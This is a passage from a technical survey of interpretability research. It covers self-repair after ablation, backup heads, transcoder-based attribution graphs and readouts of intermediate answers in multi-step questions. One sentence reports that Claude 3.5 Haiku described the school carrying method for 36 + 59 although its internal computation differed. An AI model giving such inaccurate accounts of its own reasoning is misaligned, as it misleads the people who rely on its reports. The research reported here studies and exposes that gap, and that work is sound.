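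To find out why, the researchers recorded every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the token was gone. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and when the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP blocks.

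The Hydra experiments removed whole attention layers and used one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads and tested several model families on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the Pythia models' training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

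Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the original loss on another. Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair limits the harm to circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a search will usually still find them even if ablation understates their effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

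They also report informally that the model does not seem to compensate when previous-token or induction heads are removed. The ablation results for the induction chain are consistent with this.

### Backups, suppression and normalisation

A behaviour can survive an ablation for at least three reasons, and only a backup provides a parallel route to the answer.

| Source of repair | In the intact model | After the ablation |
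|---|---|---|
| Backup head | Adds little to the answer's score | Adds more |
| Released suppression | A later component lowers the answer's score | The component lowers it less |
| Normalisation | Divides the whole residual stream by its size | Divides by a smaller number, so the remaining contributions grow |

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained the second kind by studying the negative name mover L10H7 on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

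In the name task, L10H7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers are predicting it. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the prediction of "Mary" weakens less than one would expect. L10H7 and the other negative head together accounted for 39% of this self-repair. Both heads read the name movers' output and counteract it, so they are a later step in a chain rather than substitutes that copy the right name.

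According to McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights, the name movers' output makes negative heads attend more to the name and backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. It isn't clear what signal normally suppresses them. When the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary", most backup heads hardly changed.

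Normalisation can produce apparent repair with no later component involved. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes the stream slightly smaller and normalisation then scales everything up by 2%, the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda found that this scaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough indication. Zero ablation tended to change the scale more than other replacement values. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation increased the scaling on every token examined, while substituting the head's output from unrelated text increased it on about 91% of tokens.

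Gong and colleagues added up what different groups of heads in GPT-2 small contributed directly to the gap between the two names' logits, which gives an idea of how much of the repair comes from the known backups.

| Heads | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The eight backups gained about 1.1 and the other heads about 1.2, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation from attention heads. The other heads include the two negative heads, and part of that group's gain came from these two suppressing less.

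### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups partly by accident. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, looks for them systematically. The analyst chooses a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and measures how much the effect of ablating each other component u grows when S is gone:

score(u) = E(u with S removed) − E(u with S present)

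E measures how much ablating u changes the model's output. Let vᵢ be the resulting change in the logit of token i, and pᵢ the probability that the intact model gives that token. Then, averaged over prompts,

E = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting v̄ makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The calculation covers all tokens and does not use the right answer.

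Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be found by measuring components one at a time in the intact model. Their example amounts to an output of q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. Changing b has no effect while q is 1, so the backup is indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the primary set is removed and the output equals b. They also prove that the change in a component's effect when the primary set is removed combines its interactions with that set at every order, pairwise and higher, so the method does not have to measure them separately.

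To test the method, they ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backups fell. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best standard attribution score computed on the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement over the standard score came from the subtraction. Four of the known backups ranked in the top eight and about six in the top twenty.

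Other ways of using the name movers as a reference did about as well. Applying the same subtraction to the attribution method that had scored 0.665 raised its score to 0.938. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed the name movers' activity, with no ablation, gave 0.93. These results are stronger evidence for comparing the two states of the model than for using this particular score.

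Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers, which gives any method based on that removal an advantage. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to make a second list, of heads that attend to and copy the right name but contribute little directly. Three of its five heads were among the known backups, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list.

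Several controls addressed the possibility that any sufficiently damaging ablation would expose the same heads:

- **Other primary sets.** From 5,000 random groups of three heads, the researchers kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in output and depth. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of only 0.40.
- **Depth.** All eight backups are in the last three layers. Ranking only the heads in those layers still gave 0.909.
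- **Normalisation.** Holding the scaling factors at their intact values raised the AUC to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects. Normalisation therefore did not create the signal.

With the name movers removed, changes in the backups' outputs also helped preserve the gap between the names. Holding the eight backups at their original outputs lowered the gap by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers alone reduced the gap by 0.28 and removing the backups alone reduced it by 0.30, but removing both groups reduced it by 1.30. By the interaction measure, the groups are strongly redundant (+0.72). About half of the original gap of 2.57 remained after both groups were removed.

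The loss of 0.28 out of 2.57 is 11%, compared with the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. The two figures do not measure the same quantity, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on 15 templates, while Gong and colleagues used a single template and zero ablation, which also removes the constant part of a head's output. In both studies, the model kept most of its preference for the right name.

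Gong and colleagues then added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups. They measured incompleteness as the difference between what the full model and the circuit each lose when the name movers are removed. Adding the eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding random heads left it at 0.50. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18. However, removing those heads changed the model's output quite differently from removing the known backups, so a low incompleteness score does not prove that the added heads are the right ones.

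The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, which covered four kinds of primary set, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researchers also tested eight other models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, from families including Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. In each, they removed a primary set of four induction heads along with the ten heads that the method ranked highest, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences. In all eight models the damage was greater than with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. But the attribution method that had scored 0.665 on the name task averaged a factor of 6.9 without using the primary set. None of these eight models has a list of known backups, and removing a head can cause damage even if it isn't a backup,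 so the tests show that the method finds important heads in these models but not that it finds backups.

### Do backups exist without ablation?

Rushing and Nanda object to evidence from ablation because it can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Training never prepared the model for such states, so its response may be an accident that reveals little about normal operation. Repair through normalisation is an example, because it follows from the arithmetic of rescaling. McGrath and colleagues ask why a model would have a mechanism for surviving the loss of a layer, which would waste parameters if layers never fail in use. They speculate that training itself may sometimes break components, which would make robustness useful at that stage.

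Some of the evidence for backups comes from the intact GPT-2 small model, where the known backups attend to the right name almost six times as strongly as other heads do, on average, and together add 0.57 to the gap. The backups also respond gradually to the loss of the name movers. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output by 25%, the backups' output grew by about 4%, and this increase rose steadily to 15% as the name movers' output fell to zero. A small reduction disturbs the model less than a full ablation does, so the backups' response is not just a reaction to an extreme intervention, though even a small reduction is artificial.

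Later layers also appear to react routinely to earlier ones. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers in ordinary runs on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and weakening the contribution reduced the opposition. Released suppression therefore looks like a side effect of normal processing. The finding explains less about backup heads, because partly reversing a contribution is not the same as replacing it, and GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

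The most direct reply to the objection is that Rushing and Nanda observed the backup heads copying names on ordinary text in intact runs, though they do not say how often this happens. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to detect that it is needed does it and signals that it is done. If that head is missing, a later head detects the need and does the job instead. In support, they found that a backup starts copying names when it receives the residual stream from before the name movers acted, although this too is an intervention. On this account, a head is a backup only on prompts where an earlier head has already done the job.

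## Tracing features on single prompts: several routes to one answer

The name circuit in GPT-2 small describes average behaviour over many similar sentences, and its nodes are whole attention heads. An attribution graph describes the model's behaviour on a single prompt in finer detail. Its nodes are mostly the features active on that prompt, and its arrows are their direct effects on one another and on the output. These graphs usually show several routes to one answer, often including a chain of steps, but the number and length of the routes depend partly on how researchers build the graph.

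### Building the graph

Individual neurons in an MLP block often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a substitute for the MLP blocks. A transcoder imitates an MLP block using a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any token. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of that layer's MLP block. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can also help to reproduce the outputs of all later MLP blocks. The substitute for layer 3's output, for example, is

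ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the features in the first three layers, and W₁₃ holds the weights with which layer 1's features write to layer 3's output. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many active features.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. About 235 of those features were active on an average token. In an 18-layer research model, swapping in the largest transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts.

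To analyse one prompt, the researchers add each block's leftover error back as a fixed quantity, shown in the graph as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

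Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to compute:

effect of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the total strength of the routes from s to t that pass through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but no other feature. The effects on a feature add up to its input.

The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. They scale the arrows into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, put the results in a matrix A and compute

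B = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers direct effects, A² covers paths of two arrows, and later terms cover longer paths, so B measures how much each node influences every other along all paths. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prune the arrows in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500.

Researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features on this prompt respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers group the three features into one supernode.

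The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress a supernode in that model, usually by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, and check whether later features and the answer change as predicted. They keep the attention patterns frozen in these tests too, which makes a feature's direct effect on the next one almost certain to appear, so the indirect effects are more informative. For example, if A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C.

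### Dallas, addition and basketball

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and the word "capital" excites features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both excite features that promote "Austin".

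Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate answer and then uses it to find the capital.

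The graph also has arrows running directly from the Dallas features to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues describe these as a shortcut that coexists with the two-step reasoning. They compare this structure to the coherent feedforward loop, a common pattern in biological networks in which a source affects a target both directly and through an intermediate.

For addition, the standard example is 36 + 59. One route works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 excite a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which excites a feature for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the answer, for instance by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Together, the routes give 95. When asked how it found the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

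Each route needs an intermediate step. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so for any feature f

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

where f(1, 4) is the input that the feature receives when the model adds 1 and 4. Suppose the feature should be active only when the sum is 5. Both terms on the left must be positive, which forces at least one on the right to be positive, and the feature is then wrongly active for a sum of 4 or 6. The lookup features get around this by detecting particular combinations of inputs, which later features can merge into a sum. The same constraint applies to ordinary neurons, so the addition circuit consists of parallel chains.

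Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit route and left the size estimate mostly intact, so the answer became 98. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number disrupted the size estimate and left the last digit mostly intact. The routes are joint because each supplies information the other lacks. However, suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, which fits no obvious rule. Earlier researchers described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues call what they found a "Graph of Heuristics", because simple rules about the inputs feed into more precise rules about the output.

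The last example is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One route starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan, raises "basketball" and lowers "football". Suppressing the starting features of either route had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller effect on the other route, as expected if the routes are parallel. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same two routes. Suppressing the routes one at a time does not show whether they are additive or joint.

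Lindsey and colleagues conclude that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception", because they found several for almost every prompt they investigated. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

Every residual network contains many paths from input to output, so finding several routes is weak evidence on its own. It is stronger evidence that some of the routes do different jobs and that suppressing one can leave another mostly intact. The graphs are less useful for finding redundancy. An arrow's size measures how much a feature contributed on this prompt, not whether the model would give the same answer without it. A backup that is inactive when the model runs normally has no node in the graph.

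### How the method changes the picture

Ameisen and colleagues chose cross-layer transcoders partly because they shorten the paths from input to output. On the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph replaced with features in layer 1.

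Some of this shortening is harmless. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks whatever earlier layers wrote. Later layers have to amplify this information to keep it usable, and a per-layer graph shows each round of amplification as a separate step. But the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt also showed Copenhagen features exciting a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

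Pruning removes the weakest routes, so a behaviour supported by many weak routes will look more concentrated than it is. For one acronym prompt, a loose threshold left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, which differs from the completeness of a circuit.

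Grouping features into supernodes can merge distinct routes, but leaving them ungrouped can make what an analyst would see as one step appear as several parallel nodes in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The job of promoting that word was spread over many narrower features. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

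Holding attention fixed in an attribution graph hides some chains completely. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it does not show why the model attended to that word, because it omits the step in which an induction circuit matches the second "Aunt" with the first. A two-step chain therefore looks like a direct route, and interventions that also hold attention fixed cannot reveal this error.

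The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building these graphs, still freezes attention and lists this as its first limitation. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools, includes a newer graph generator from OpenMOSS that also traces attention.

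### Mechanistic faithfulness

Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list by different steps. Likewise, a transcoder can reproduce a model's activations by a mechanism the model does not use. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the transcoder works the same way as the model. It is a stricter requirement than matching the output, and it matters most when the two mechanisms would behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

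Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs' predictions by ablating features on 20 prompts and measuring the effects on later features. The predicted influences and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes inside the original and substitute models. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are least reliable for long chains.

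Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example of how a transcoder can go wrong. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same two-part solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced its answer directly, which reduced the sparsity penalty by using one active feature in place of three. The original network treats this list like any other, so the memorised answer existed only in the transcoder.

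Olah largely removed the memorising feature by also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, which records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. He presents the result as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where neurons help represent several features at once.

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint review of circuit research on Neuronpedia, with replications and extensions of the attribution-graph work. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) lists open-source cross-layer transcoders among the accompanying releases. These transcoders let other groups check the method on models they could examine themselves.

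The most direct test of whether the method preserves chains comes from Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out both XORs and the second combines them. Removing the second layer's single neuron destroys the network's ability to produce the answer.

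A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder had replaced a real two-step chain with parallel one-step routes. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages this replacement because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs roughly twice (the square root of four) the penalty of a feature that writes to one, whereas four separate features incur four times the penalty. Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer's vector separately. One reader of their online write-up had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference.

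They also found signs of the problem in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

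The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behaviour. Gemma 2 2B completes a list of verbs in the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph combined general features for lists of present-tense verbs with features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph connected the answer mainly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text. Suppressing the present-tense features changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence, so these features affect the model's output. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense features in the cross-layer graph. They accept that the cross-layer account could be right in this case, since nobody knows the model's true circuit.

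These results make the chain in the Dallas finding more convincing than the direct route. Cross-layer transcoders tend to turn chains into direct routes, so a chain that still appears in the graph is stronger evidence, and the California swap supports it separately. The transcoder could produce the direct arrows from Dallas to "Austin" even if the model had no shortcut, and the swap does not test those arrows.

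### Neurons in place of transcoder features

One way to avoid an unfaithful substitute is to use the model's own neurons as nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged the belief that this makes circuits too large. Earlier comparisons had used an MLP block's outputs to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations inside the block, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. These neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits built from learned features.

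They then traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They found 257 neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the categories from Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. In most of a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

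Finding these groups in a different model and without a transcoder makes it less likely that they are artifacts of the transcoder. But the researchers knew which categories to look for and selected fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand. Their method also freezes attention when it estimates importance, so switching to neurons does not restore the missing part of an induction chain.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source per-layer transcoders and found many features that closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In late layers, these "neuron features" accounted for around half of all feature activity. They also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's resemblance to the original MLP block. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of the whole transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to that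 of the MLP block. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the remaining features reached about 0.05.

Addition is an example of this overlap. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP block. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and ablating the features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

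Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence on cross-layer transcoders is more limited but consistent with their toy network results. In two open-source examples, features that relied more on writing to later layers tended to resemble individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation.

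Neurons have their own disadvantages. At the same number of active units, graphs built from neurons left more of the computation unexplained than graphs built from Google's public Gemma Scope transcoders, though other transcoders did no better than neurons. Neurons are also much worse than transcoders at isolating specific concepts. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did.

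The choice between neurons and transcoder features also affects how many routes a graph contains. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22, each of which also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons can represent "red" cleanly. A neuron graph may therefore show three parallel nodes where a transcoder graph shows one.

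## Reading out intermediate answers: are multi-step questions solved step by step?

On the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to find Texas first and then use it to find Austin. We can't tell from one prompt whether models usually answer such questions this way. Other researchers have tested hundreds or thousands of questions with a simpler measurement. They try to read the intermediate answer from the residual stream and record the first layer where it appears. In early studies of two-step questions, the intermediate answer usually appeared before the final one. With longer questions the order is sometimes reversed, though how much that reveals about the model is disputable.

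### The step-by-step hypothesis

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can combine two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the facts. According to the step-by-step hypothesis, an early group of layers finds John Lennon and a later group uses that result to find Yoko Ono. In a question with k steps, each entity comes from the one before it:

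eᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ(eᵢ, rᵢ), for i = 0, …, k − 1

Here e₀ is the entity named in the question (the subject), rᵢ is a relation such as "performer of", and Fᵢ is the calculation one group of layers carries out. This circuit is sequential, so if the hypothesis is right, the bridge entities should appear in order at increasing depth, with the final answer last.

A model could also reach the right answer without the bridge entity. It might associate "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono because the two often occur together in its training data, or it might name someone famous for being a spouse. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) describes another possibility, in which the model merges two relations into one. The language of a person's hometown, for example, is usually that person's mother tongue. Such routes would run in parallel with the chain, and a model could use several at once.

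### The logit lens and Patchscopes

A language model makes its prediction by multiplying the last layer's vector by a matrix W, which gives a score for every token, and then converting the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same calculation to the vector h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(Wh)

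If "John" has a high probability at layer 10, the researcher takes this as a sign that the model has identified John Lennon by then. The logit lens works poorly in early layers, whose vectors may not yet be in a form that W can decode. It also decodes only one token, so it cannot distinguish John Lennon from any other John.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the model itself to decode its internal vectors. The researcher copies a vector from the original run into a run on a different prompt, and the model continues from there. To identify an entity, the researcher uses a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder, "x". The copied vector replaces the vector at the placeholder. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the researcher counts Lennon as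 readable at the layer the vector came from. The logit lens is the special case in which the copied vector goes straight to the last layer.

Patchscopes can show how a model works out which name it is reading in the early layers. As a model processed the last word of "Alexander the Great", the read-out changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the decoding run's layers after the patch can add information of their own. A vector that represents only "the performer of Imagine" might produce the name John Lennon because the decoding run looked it up. A successful read-out therefore shows that the model can get from the vector to the name, but it doesn't show that the original run had already done so.

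### Early support from two-step questions

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on 45,595 two-step prompts and three Llama 2 models. They tested each step separately. For the first, they compared "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same prompt about "Thriller". If the model works out who the singer is, Stevie Wonder should score higher with the first prompt. At the best layer, this happened for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 50% expected by chance.

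For the second step, they nudged the vector in the direction that most increased Stevie Wonder's score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for at most 61–65% of prompts, again against 50% by chance, and larger models did no better.

Both tests succeeded on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. That is weaker evidence for a chain than it sounds, because two unrelated tests with the same individual success rates would both succeed about as often. In the smallest model, for example, the individual rates were 0.71 and 0.64, so unrelated tests would both succeed at a rate of about 0.45, and the highest joint rate was 0.46. But results varied widely between kinds of question. In the largest model, up to 12 of the 52 kinds gave strong evidence of both steps.

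Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to look for the order of the steps. They first removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they tested "The spouse of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer is". This removed about 13% of their 82,020 questions for Llama 3 8B. They then read the bridge entity at the last token of the phrase that describes it ("Imagine") and the final answer at the last token of the prompt ("is").

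In all six models tested, the bridge entity became readable before the answer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. These averages cover only the questions on which the read-out worked. Even when the models answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable in only 46–75% of cases, depending on the model.

Biran and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. If the models work step by step, it might be expected to appear there before the answer. In three of the six models, however, the answer became readable there first. In Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable at layer 13.5 on average and the bridge entity at layer 14.3. The models could still be working step by step, since the last token may receive the information it needs about John Lennon in a form that the read-out cannot turn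 into his name.

Biran and colleagues used the hypothesis to explain why models sometimes answer each step correctly on its own but get the combined question wrong. If the model computes the bridge entity too late, the remaining layers may not store the second fact. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in a second run on the same prompt. This technique, called back-patching, sends the vector through some layers a second time. It corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

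These percentages are based on a lenient criterion, which counted a question as corrected if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which will work. The results show that many failures can be corrected without adding new knowledge to the model, but not that a late first step caused those failures.

### Layer-order inversion

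In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order holds for longer questions. They ran GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four steps and known intermediate answers. Their main analysis covers questions that a model answered correctly both as a whole and one step at a time. The table gives the average first layer at which they could read each entity with Patchscopes. The subject token is the last token of the entity named in the question.

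| Model and steps | Questions | First bridge entity, subject token | First bridge entity, last token | Final answer, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 233 | 4.35 | 7.81 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three | 133 | 3.60 | 9.91 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four | 42 | 5.37 | 13.00 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3, two | 609 | 4.61 | 11.81 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3, three | 330 | 4.08 | 17.75 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3, four | 275 | 5.61 | 19.43 | 4.24 |

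In four-step questions to Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last token at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity was readable at the subject token at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. If each step depends on the result of the previous one, the model should not complete the fourth step before the first.

By this comparison, the averages are reversed only for Llama 3 on four-step questions, and never for GPT-J. In Llama 3, the bridge entity comes first by several layers on two-step questions and by about half a layer on three-step questions.

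Averages can mislead here too, because each one covers only the questions on which that entity was readable. Liu and colleagues also counted individual Llama 3 questions for which both entities were readable. The answer became readable strictly before the other entity in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions. The averages for two-step questions show no sign of this effect.

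### Recall first, select later

To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues propose that the model does not wait for each intermediate answer. In early layers, the MLP blocks recall many entities related to the question, possibly including the final answer. This happens at the subject token and also at later tokens, where more of the question is available as context. Attention in deeper layers then selects the entity that fits. They write the probability of the final answer eₙ to a question x as a sum over possible routes π:

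P(eₙ | x) = Σ P(π | x) P(eₙ | π, x)

A model can answer a multi-step question by working through the steps or by recalling the answer directly. On this account, the earlier studies found step-by-step chains because these were the most likely route for two-step questions, and direct recall matters more as questions get longer. Liu and colleagues compare early recall at the last token to human intuition because it can favour an answer without taking part in the intermediate steps. This recall cannot affect those steps at the subject token, because attention only carries information forward through the text.

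Back-patching is also compatible with this account. Biran and colleagues would say it returns the bridge entity to layers that store the second fact, while Liu and colleagues suggest it strengthens the early recall of the answer. The success rate alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

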